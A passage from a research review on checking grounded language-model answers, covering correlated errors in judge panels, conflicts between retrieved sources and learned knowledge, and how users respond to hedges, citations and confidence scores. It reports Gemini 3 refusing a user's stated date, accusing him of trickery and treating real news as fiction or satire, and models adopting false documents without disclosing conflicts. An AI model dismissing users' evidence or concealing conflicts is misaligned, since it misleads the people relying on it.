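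*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions without sources.

| Study | Closely related judges | Their correlation | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarinci and colleagues | One model, different prompts | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first kind of probe | Models in one family | 0.36 | 0.26 |
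| Kohli | Models in one family | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | Models in one family | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Models in one family | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Using a model from another family is clearly better than rewording the prompt, but only slightly better than using another model from the same family. Kohli's within-family figure is based on only two pairs of models, and the three most correlated pairs in that study all combined models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60. A developer would learn more by measuring how much two particular models' errors overlap than by checking which companies made them.

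Correlations between pairs of judges also may not show how often a whole panel fails. Suppose each of three judges accepts 20 out of 100 false claims, and each pair shares eight errors. With the same pairwise correlations, the panel could be unanimously wrong eight times, if all three pairs share the same eight errors, or never, if each pair shares a different eight.

Chen found a similar gap in a larger test of 67 models on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on the same 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. No vote among their answers could have been right on those problems. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so a few grading mistakes would change it noticeably.

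### Checking agreement against sources

A system that seeks more evidence only when judges disagree will never catch an error they all share. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, therefore propose testing a panel for shared errors in advance:

1. Three judges assess a set of labelled false claims from memory.
2. The system measures the correlation between their false acceptances. It also compares how often all three accept the same false claim with the rate expected from independent errors.
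3. It marks the panel as high-risk if the correlation is above 0.15, unanimous errors are more than 1.5 times as common as expected, and chance is an unlikely explanation.
4. When a majority of a high-risk panel accepts a new claim, the same judges assess it again with a reference text. The system accepts the claim only if a majority still does.

The warning applies to the panel's judgement of a type of claim, not to any single claim. Once the system has marked a panel as high-risk, it checks every claim the panel accepts, but claims the panel rejected from memory stay rejected.

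Zhou and Lin used three small models and true statements in which they had altered a number, such as a film's release date:

| Method | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote from memory | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| Check sources only when judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% |
| JuryProbe | 0% | 58.1% |
| Check sources for every claim | 0% | 100% |

JuryProbe made about half as many source checks as the last method, but it discarded 42% of the true claims because it never reviewed a rejection. Making fewer checks helps when references are hard to find, but in grounded generation the system usually has the source already, so giving it to the judges from the start seems better.

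The altered numbers were easy to catch because they directly contradicted the reference texts. A test with 190 false scientific claims was harder. All three models accepted ten of the claims when judging from memory, but no claim was accepted by all three when they had evidence. The correlation between their errors fell from 0.31 to 0.25 with the key sentences and to 0.11 with the full abstract. Each model also accepted far fewer false claims, with rates falling from 10–43% to 1–7%. A good source therefore reduced shared errors mainly by making each model more accurate, although the remaining errors still overlapped.

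References had the opposite effect on claims that contradicted themselves. By majority vote, the judges accepted 1.3% of these claims from memory and 13.8% with a reference, perhaps because they were comparing the claim with the text instead of checking whether it made sense.

### When both models read the wrong passage

Models that otherwise err independently will still make the same mistake if they read the same misleading document. Suppose two models would otherwise accept 10% and 5% of false claims independently, but for 3% of false claims, the search returns an outdated document that supports the claim, and both models accept it. The share of false claims that both accept rises from 0.5% to about 3.5%, and the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to about 0.28. The weaker model now rejects only 56% of the false claims that the better one accepts, the same share as with the correlation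 of 0.26 in the first table.

Choosing a verifier from another model family would not remove these errors. The verifier would need to run its own search, preferably with different queries or in another collection. Even a separate search may return the same leaflet, as it did in the lighthouse example. In the cardiology test, where both judges read the same passages, the second judge repeated nearly half of the first judge's mistaken rejections.

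Zhou and Lin also tried a simple keyword search, which found relevant evidence for fewer than half of the false scientific claims. Their system still accepted only about 2% of those claims, but it also accepted only about 30% of true claims, down from 59.5%. When the judges lacked useful evidence, they mostly rejected the claim. Last year's leaflet is more dangerous than missing evidence because it looks like good evidence but is out of date.

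### A test on grounded claims

In much of this evidence, models judged claims without a source. Kohli's judges did have a premise, Amazon's had a product description, and three of Gorbett and colleagues' five datasets included a text. But all of these claims came from prepared datasets, not from answers a generator wrote from retrieved documents. The closest existing design is Jin and colleagues' test, in which models judged one another's wrong answers about medical images, but errors in reading scans may overlap more than errors in reading text.

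Researchers could test whether a second model makes different mistakes on grounded text by having models from several families answer questions from the same documents. People would label whether the documents support each claim and, separately, whether it is true. Every model would then judge every claim, with the name of the model that wrote it hidden. The main comparison would be between the shares of false claims that each verifier accepts from different generators. Comparing verifiers of similar accuracy would separate the effect of model family from that of skill.

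The experiment should also vary the verifier's evidence. Some verifiers would read the generator's passages, while others would run a new search. For some questions, the researchers would plant an outdated document in the collection. They could then see whether a second search reduces shared errors more than a second model does.

Such a test would need many false claims. At the 10% and 5% error rates used earlier, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share of the generator's false claims that the verifier accepts from about 29% to 22%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 700 false claims for each type of pairing, or fewer if both kinds of verifier judged the same claims. If only 2% of claims were false, people would have to label about 35,000 claims to find 700 false ones, so the researchers would probably need to choose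 documents that cause more mistakes.

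## When learned knowledge overrides the evidence

A second search that finds this year's leaflet helps only if the model uses it. If the model learned in training that the lighthouse opens at 10 o'clock, it may write that time even with the new hours in its prompt. Researchers call a disagreement between the source and the model's learned knowledge a knowledge conflict. Early experiments on such conflicts seemed to contradict each other.

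### Stubborn models and compliant ones

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that contained the answer to a question and swapped that answer for another name. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan, not Germany, in 1917. They tested T5 models, early language models from Google, on questions that the models had answered correctly from the original passage. Their main measure was the memorisation ratio:

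M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer and p_s is the share that give the substituted one. Models trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, while models trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. On questions like those in the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

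Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found models much more willing to accept evidence that contradicted their memory. They first had each model answer a question from memory, then had ChatGPT write a passage supporting a different answer. When the prompt contained two such passages and none supporting the original answer, the memorisation ratio (how often a model kept its original answer rather than switching to the passages' answer) was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

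The usual explanation is that swapping one name leaves a passage that makes little sense. One of Xie and colleagues' examples put the Washington Monument in London, "USA's capital". The models they tested mostly kept their original answers when shown passages with swapped names, so how the passage was written clearly mattered. But the rewritten passages also contained invented support. One that named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France cited an official government website. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of coherence from the effect of extra detail.

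Training probably explains another part of the difference. Longpre and colleagues trained their models on many of the questions they later altered. For the Natural Questions model, the memorisation ratio was 29.5% on training questions but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training. Much of the model's tendency to repeat memorised answers therefore involved answers it had been trained on, so the result is weak evidence about how an assistant handles a question it has not seen before.

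### Three situations

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such studies disagree because they have compared different situations. To test this, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions about films, books and other subjects from PopQA and divided them into three equal groups by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question, one sentence asserted a wrong answer of the right kind, such as another director for a film. Five models then had to deal with that sentence in three situations:

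- *Document alone.* The prompt gives the sentence and then the question.
- *After a prior answer.* The conversation already contains the question and the model's own answer. The next message begins "New source disagrees", gives the sentence and repeats the question.
- *Instructed choice.* The prompt tells the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge instead. This part used 100 of the questions.

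The table shows how often each model followed the wrong sentence. The two middle columns break down the results after a prior answer.

| Model | Document alone | After a prior answer | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
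| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

Instructions had the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, all five models did so every time. A prior answer had a smaller effect, which was greatest for well-known subjects. Gemini hardly changed after giving its own answer, but it could resist the sentence when instructed to.

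Claude's drop from 99.1% to 85.1% has at least two possible causes, because the longer conversation added both the model's own answer and a warning of conflict, "New source disagrees". Without a document, Claude answered only 52.0% of the questions correctly, so following the wrong sentence often meant replacing one error with another. DeepSeek's 53.4% overstates its resistance, because about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer.

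The experiment supports the idea that the situation matters, but it doesn't test the explanation for the original disagreement. Every contradicting source was a single plain sentence, so writing quality never varied. Jeripity Venkata also reduces Longpre and colleagues' results to a single 47% rate, which hides the large differences between their training sets.

### What a draft may do to the reviser

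The reviser in a checking loop usually has both the draft and the new evidence in its prompt. This resembles the conversation with a prior answer in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, so the draft may make the reviser less likely to accept a correction, though the experiment did not measure this. The reviser also gets a verdict and an instruction to fix a particular claim. Instructions had a larger effect than prior answers, so they may offset some or all of the draft's influence.

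Xie and colleagues came closer to the conditions of a loop when they showed a model a passage it had written in support of its own answer, along with one contrary passage. ChatGPT's memorisation ratio rose from 3.7% to 43.0%, and GPT-4's from 8.9% to 65.4%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a reader with no opinion would choose each side about half the time, and ChatGPT chose the contrary passage more often than that. Six of the eight models favoured their own answer, but all except GPT-4 had ratios below 59%. Much of the rise may have come from seeing evidence for both sides, regardless of who wrote it.

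The order of the passages also mattered. Llama2-7B kept its own answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 82.8% when it came second. A developer who moves the draft below the evidence could therefore change the result without intending to.

How the prompt presents the draft may matter too. When Jeripity Venkata reported the earlier answer in the user's message ("You said...") instead of placing it in the model's own turn, Claude followed the new sentence 94.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.2%. Llama did not benefit. Similarly, models in Tsui's tests corrected planted errors far more often in a user's message than in their own replies. Developers therefore have a reason to supply the draft as ordinary text in a fresh prompt, or to hide the old sentences from the reviser, as SERC does.

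A direct test would give one reviser the same evidence and verdicts under three conditions: the draft appears in the reviser's own turn, in the user's message, or not at all. Half of the verdicts should be wrong, because otherwise a reviser that obeyed every verdict would look perfect.

### Evidence that the model never opens

With live web search, the model also controls how much of the evidence it reads. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, including footballers' clubs, company officers and warnings on drug labels. They first tested GPT-5.6 Luna with its own web search, then gave Luna and six configurations of open models a fixed list of ten results for almost every fact. Each list included a page with the current answer.

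Search helped every model, and with the fixed results it raised accuracy on true-or-false claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. When the models gave an answer to an open question, they were right between 85.8% and 95.4% of the time. Outdated answers were uncommon. In one case, Luna was asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March.

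Using its own search, Luna answered 53.6% of the time from snippets, the short extracts in a list of results, without opening a page. Across all the models with fixed results, answers from snippets were outdated more often:

| What the model read | Outdated answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets only | 87 of 1,366 | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 17 of 990 | 1.7% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 8 of 632 | 1.3% |

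This is an association, and differences between the models may explain part of it. The small qwen3-8b, which had the lowest accuracy on open questions, opened no page in 76.0% of its searches, compared with 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b. The questions that led models to open pages may also have differed from the others.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed how the page reached the model. Walters and colleagues took 50 claims that named an athlete's former club and counted how often three models endorsed them:

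| Evidence | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results to explore | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Current page already in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Placing the page in the prompt removed all of gemma's errors, and gemma had not opened a page in any of its 14 failures with search. It failed on these claims mostly because it did not find and open the evidence.

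The qwen results suggest that outdated answers can come from outdated sources as well as from training. Without evidence, qwen endorsed only one old claim, perhaps because the prompt let it reply that it could not verify the claim. With search, it endorsed 16. The search results may have misled it, since the snippets included the former club for 70% of the sports facts and the current club for 72%.

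A verifier could catch many of these errors by opening the cited page. Outdated answers to open questions had 33 relevant citations, and 27 of them led to pages that contradicted the answer. For current answers, the figure was 6 of 694. Repeating the question can also help. Walters and colleagues re-ran 157 failed checks of short fact sheets, restating the whole prompt after each page the model opened, and the models got 41 right. Liu found a similar benefit from restating a disclosure next to the point of decision.

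### How the old answer wins inside the model

The eight claims that qwen endorsed with the current page in its prompt show that access to evidence isn't always enough. Researchers have looked for the cause in each layer's attention step, which reads the prompt, and its feed-forward step, which adds learned knowledge.

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) compared faithful and hallucinated answers from Llama-2-7B, focusing especially on copying heads, the parts of the attention step that carry words forward from the prompt. For each attention head, the study measured how closely the model's internal state for a new word resembled its states for the source words the head attended to most. In 1,006 of 1,024 heads, the resemblance was greater in faithful answers. Further analysis suggested that the model usually attended to the right information but failed to carry it into the answer.

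They measured the contribution of each feed-forward step by comparing word probabilities from the logit lens before and after it. The score is

P = JSD(before ‖ after)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. If a step changes the probability of "11" from 0.7 to 0.4 and that of "10" from 0.3 to 0.6, the JSD is about 0.046, using natural logarithms. In the later layers, hallucinated answers had higher JSD than faithful ones.

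Sun and colleagues interpret a high score as too much learned knowledge, but the score doesn't show which way the probabilities changed. A step that changed them the other way, towards the correct time, would get the same score.

In a causal test, they added noise to the copying heads' attention and, separately, amplified the later feed-forward steps. Both changes reduced the probability of faithful answers more than the same changes to other parts of the model did. This is evidence that the model needs these parts working properly to write faithful text. It doesn't prove that they cause hallucinations in ordinary use, and it comes from a small model released in 2023. CoRect's results bear more directly on ordinary use, because answers became more faithful when its developers cancelled the feed-forward steps' suppression of words from the source.

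Walters and colleagues traced how the scores of two competing answers changed from layer to layer. Their prompts contained a short fact sheet that gave an athlete's old club, such as Newcastle United for the footballer Anthony Gordon. One version also included the player's current Wikipedia page, which named Barcelona. At layer 35 of qwen3-8b, adding the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, and the model answered Barcelona.

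The next table shows the average effect of adding the page, measured in the upper third of each model's layers. Scores are comparable only within one model.

| Model | New club, model updated | New club, model failed | Old club, model updated | Old club, model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | +19.03 | +5.67 | −21.19 | −0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +2.34 | +0.92 | −2.39 | −0.81 |
| qwen3-8b | +9.46 | +3.42 | −7.39 | −2.41 |

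Even when a model failed, the page raised the new club's score, though by less than in the successful cases, and it did much less to lower the old club's score. In qwen and gpt-oss, the new club led at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it near the end. In gemma, the old club rose first and stayed ahead. The account in which late layers restore an old answer therefore fits qwen and gpt-oss but not gemma.

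Walters and colleagues acknowledge that these readings describe the failure but do not show what caused it. Researchers could test for a cause by copying a layer's state from a successful run into a failed one and checking whether the answer changes. The prompt also mentioned the old club, so the late layers may have been restoring something the model had just read rather than something it learned in training.

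That feature makes the experiment closely resemble a revision loop, where the prompt contains both an old claim and the evidence against it. Gemma repeated the old club in 9 of 71 cases, gpt-oss in 34 of 57 and qwen in 13 of 53. Every prompt stated the old club, so it is impossible to tell from these counts how many of the failures happened because it was there.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In the best-known example of a model rejecting new information, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day early, in November 2025, and told it what year it was. The model would not accept this, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's training data ended in 2024, that it had no internet connection at first, and that it accused Karpathy of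 trickery. Once it could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologised.

The model treated the end of its training data as the present day, but data that end in 2024 show only that the present is no earlier than 2024. Companies release models months after the training data end, and people keep using them long after release, so a later year was likely. The model therefore had good reason to accept the user's claim that the year was later, even though a user's word is weak evidence for many claims.

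The same mistake can lead a model to dismiss a sound source. The LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes Gemini 3 editing a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. A summary of the model's reasoning called the newsletter "a purely fictional scenario". In February 2026, another user found that, in its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro still treated search results about current news as satire or a simulation, although its final answers were nearly always reasonable.

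These anecdotes involve one family of models, so they can't show how common the problem is. They do suggest that a verifier could treat this year's leaflet as fiction and reject every new fact in it. Stating the date in the prompt is a sensible precaution, but the problem occurred even though Karpathy had told Gemini the year and every prompt in Walters and colleagues' main tests gave the date.

### When the source is the problem

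A model is right to rely on its learned knowledge over the source if the source is false. The T5 models that answered "Germany" despite the altered passage were unfaithful to it, but their answer about the war was correct.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested obedience to false sources. They took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers popular false beliefs, and supplied the most common misconception as the only source. For a question about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the source would be a statement that it does. With an ordinary grounded prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 15.0% of the questions correctly. The study had no comparison without a source, so the result doesn't show how many of the errors the misconceptions caused.

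Their alternative, Context-Driven Decomposition, has the model write out the conflict before it answers:

1. Give the answer that the source implies.
2. Give the answer that the model's own knowledge implies.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they differ, find the statement responsible and judge whether it contradicts established facts.
5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

This raised the TruthfulQA score to 62.0%. In a larger test, Chen and colleagues used 2,250 questions, each with a sound source and an altered one:

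| Method | Sound source | Altered source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grounded prompt | 84.9% | 63.0% |
| Context-Driven Decomposition | 67.2% | 78.1% |

The method raises accuracy by 15.1 points when the source is false but lowers it by 17.7 when the source is sound. On these figures, it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of sources are false, an unusually high share. An ordinary prompt with one extra instruction, to override the source where it conflicts with established facts, produced most of the gain, scoring 73.5% on the altered sources.

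The written account of the conflict did not always determine the answer. Chen and colleagues inserted a statement into the account that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the source completely. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. For three Claude models, the relative change ranged from a 7% fall to a 3% rise, even though the method had improved their accuracy by 2.2 to 4.6 points. The inserted statement was partly an instruction, so Gemini may have been obeying it instead of relying on the account. The Claude results suggest that a sensible explanation in a loop's log may not show how the model chose between sources.

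Telling a model to rely on its own knowledge doesn't always protect it from misleading passages. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gave GPT-5.2 that instruction and then supplied different passages. The model gave the answer that matched its earlier beliefs 89.2% of the time with a supporting passage, 71.8% with an implausible contrary passage and 33.7% with a plausible one. GPT-5.5 resisted contrary evidence much better in Jeripity Venkata's test, where the prompt also warned that the document might contain errors and the contrary evidence was one sentence. Many of the plausible passages in *Task Matters* supported another acceptable answer, so GPT-5.2 wasn't necessarily adopting a falsehood when it departed from its earlier beliefs.

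A verifier's learned knowledge can also interfere with a check for support. In one example from *Task Matters*, GPT-4o had to judge an answer about treating a toothache at home. The reference answer was "Yes", and the answer agreed, repeating advice from its passage to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. This was the right decision for protecting someone with a toothache, but a false alarm in a test of agreement with the reference. If a system doesn't specify whether its verifier should judge support or truth, the verifier may judge either one.

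Current models still tend to yield to documents that are wrong. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions in health, psychology and economics. Every model had answered each question correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. When the prompt included a well-written document supporting a wrong answer, the models usually adopted that answer. Across these questions and two existing question sets, only about a third of the replies mentioned a conflict.

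Replies that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. However, Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but not in their reply. In more realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a false document, Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes requests more often than the others. GPT-5.4 complied more often, but when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than any other model. No model consistently became more cautious as the subject, the document and the possible harm gave it more reason to.

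### What would settle when to yield

If the aim is a true answer, the choice depends on how reliable the source and the model's memory are for this kind of fact. Let s be the chance that the source is right and m the chance that the memory is right. If their errors are independent and exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the source is

s(1 − m) / [s(1 − m) + m(1 − s)]

When a source and a model's memory disagree, the source has a better than even chance of being right if it is more reliable than the memory. Suppose leaflets are right about opening hours 95% of the time and a model's memory of them is right 60% of the time. When they disagree, the leaflet has about a 93% chance of being right. If the same leaflet disagreed with the model about the capital of France, and the model's memory of capitals is right 99.9% of the time, the leaflet would have about a 2% chance of being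 right.

By this reasoning, it was sensible for the models in Jeripity Venkata's test to resist more on well-known subjects, because a film's director doesn't change. A famous footballer's club is also well known, but it may have changed last month. Jeripity Venkata found that how often editors had revised a subject's Wikidata entry didn't predict resistance, but nearly all the facts tested were stable. A model needs to estimate whether a fact is likely to have changed since its training, and how often the fact appeared in training is a poor guide to that.

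Existing experiments can't identify the best policy because most of them test only one side of it. Jeripity Venkata and Luo and colleagues supplied false documents, so a model that ignored every document would have looked best. In Walters and colleagues' test with the page in the prompt, the page was always current, so a model that believed every page would have looked best. A fairer measure is

D = P(follow | source right) − P(follow | source wrong)

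D is 0 for a model that follows every source or none. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only the document, it followed 99.1% of the wrong sentences, so its D could be at most 0.9 percentage points, even if it followed every correct one.

Researchers could measure D with facts that a model answers consistently from memory, half of which have changed since its training. Each fact would have one right and one wrong passage, matched for length and style, and some passages would include a date or a publisher's name. If D rose when those details were present, the model would be using evidence about the passage's reliability. If it didn't, the model would be following or ignoring passages for reasons unrelated to whether they were right.

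The test should record separately whether the reply discloses the conflict. A model summarising a contract for a lawyer should follow the source and point out any mistakes in it. For the lighthouse visitor, the developer also needs to know how often leaflets in the collection are wrong. That rate determines whether extra resistance would prevent more errors than it causes, as it did in the choice between Chen and colleagues' two prompts.

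## How users respond to stated uncertainty

A warning improves decisions if people rely less on wrong claims and about as much as before on right ones, so lower trust is a poor measure of success on its own. Suppose an answer tells a lighthouse visitor that there is no lift and gives the winter hours, with a note that the hours come from last year's leaflet. The note should prompt the visitor to phone about the hours, but not to doubt the answer about the lift.

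### Hedges and decisions

A hedge is a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" that weakens a statement. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance, suggests using first-person hedges to reduce overreliance, which is when people accept wrong AI answers. It also warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them on their own users.

In one experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and all of them could search the web. One group had no AI answers. The other three groups saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. The first of these saw answers without hedges. In the second, some answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and in the third, some began with an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

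| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges brought a statistically significant gain over plain answers. People without AI did at least as well as any other group, but the assistant was unusually unreliable, with half its answers wrong.

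In an exploratory breakdown, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by about 8 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 when the AI was right. An impersonal hedge raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 when it was right. If these rough figures held elsewhere, a first-person hedge would improve decisions only when the hedged answer had more than about a 26% chance of being wrong (3.0/11.4), and an impersonal hedge only when that chance was above about 43%. Hedging every sentence of a mostly correct answer would then do more harm than good.

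The strength of the wording matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

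Every rate in the list is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. But the rates vary widely, and people treated the weakest phrases almost as if there were no answer. Putting "I'm not sure, maybe" in front of a claim that has a 70% chance of being right could lead nearly everyone to discard it.

Readers distinguish right answers from wrong ones poorly when a model's explanation doesn't say how confident it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. With these explanations, readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75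 to 0.78 on the same questions. On multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

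However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A hedge can show that an answer is doubtful without supplying a better one. People in the medical experiment could search the web, which may be why hedges improved their answers. In grounded generation, users can often check the source, so a hedge is more likely to help.

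### What citations do to trust

Citations give readers a place to check an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones, but adds that junk or broken links presumably would not help.

Citations can also raise trust in an answer even when they are faulty. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. The nine questions covered topics such as gun control and vaccines. People trusted answers with reference links more and were more willing to share them. Invalid, broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones.

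In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate its answers, which had zero, one or five citations. One citation raised trust about as much as five. People trusted answers with relevant links more than answers with random links taken from other participants' questions.

However, people checked citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and a check meant only holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. People gave lower ratings to answers they had checked, but this may be because doubtful readers check more. Even the relevant links came from a search run after ChatGPT had written its answer, so they played no part in producing it.

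People open more sources when researchers are watching them. In the Salesforce study *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024), researchers observed 21 people who had or were working towards a PhD. Each used Google and one of three answer engines (You Chat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity) while thinking aloud. They clicked on about one source per answer in the answer engines and about four per search on Google.

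That comparison exaggerates the difference in care, because the answer engines displayed only about four sources on average and a Google user usually has to open a page to get an answer. It is more worrying that participants checked least when they were already inclined to believe the answer. They clicked 0.48 sources on average when their question leaned towards their own opinion on a public debate, and 1.72 when it leaned the other way.

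All 21 participants complained about citations that did not support the statement beside them. One admitted that seeing a citation was usually enough: "That's it. I don't verify it." Others did check but found it tedious, because the links went to whole pages and they had to find the relevant passage themselves.

### Noticing errors in an explanation

A reader who doesn't open any sources may still notice that an explanation doesn't make sense. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 people in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each person read one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short description, then said whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had planted errors in most of the explanations.

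| Planted error | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| A missing step | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Confident wording ("definitely", "it is evident that") cut the odds that people reported an error by about 39%. That reduction would lower a detection rate of 66% to about 55%. The wording did not clearly change how much people agreed with the judgement or trusted the system, so a survey of trust would not have detected the harm.

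Moral judgements about pictures are very different from questions about a leaflet. These participants also had to look for errors because the researchers asked about them, so ordinary readers probably notice fewer. Like the participants who struggled to notice missing steps, readers are still likely to miss omissions, because they can't compare an omission with anything on the page. An answer that says children go free but leaves out "under five" looks complete. A revision loop that deletes or shortens claims can create this kind of error.

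### Comparing the forms of warning

The simplest warning is a general disclaimer. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared it with fuller warnings in an experiment with 500 people. The baseline group saw only the disclaimer, under five sample conversations about health. The other participants first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example.

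The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards written specifically about health lowered it more than general ones. They did not raise people's confidence in deciding when to use AI, which averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. However, people who knew more about AI reported greater confidence after reading the cards, so a warning may help some readers but only worry others.

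Zhou and colleagues had no group without a disclaimer, so their experiment can't show whether the usual disclaimer has any effect. They also did not test whether people became better at spotting wrong answers. The lower trust may have been deserved, but the results don't show that trust fell more for bad answers than for good ones.

Users can interpret a numerical confidence score in different ways, even though a number seems more precise. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about confidence scores, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. Some interviewees took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. Some switched between meanings during the interview. These quantities differ considerably for the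 first lighthouse draft, which had four good claims out of seven.

In the experiment, people saw answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine with confidence labels, percentages, sources, hedged wording or no indicator. The indicators slightly affected trust and perceived accuracy, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment offers little support for interviewees' expectation that a low score would soften their disappointment with a wrong answer. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever indicator they saw.

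A single score also doesn't show which parts of an answer are uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no stated uncertainty, one saw a score for the whole answer, one saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and one saw uncertain words shaded in red. Everyone could open links or search.

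| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

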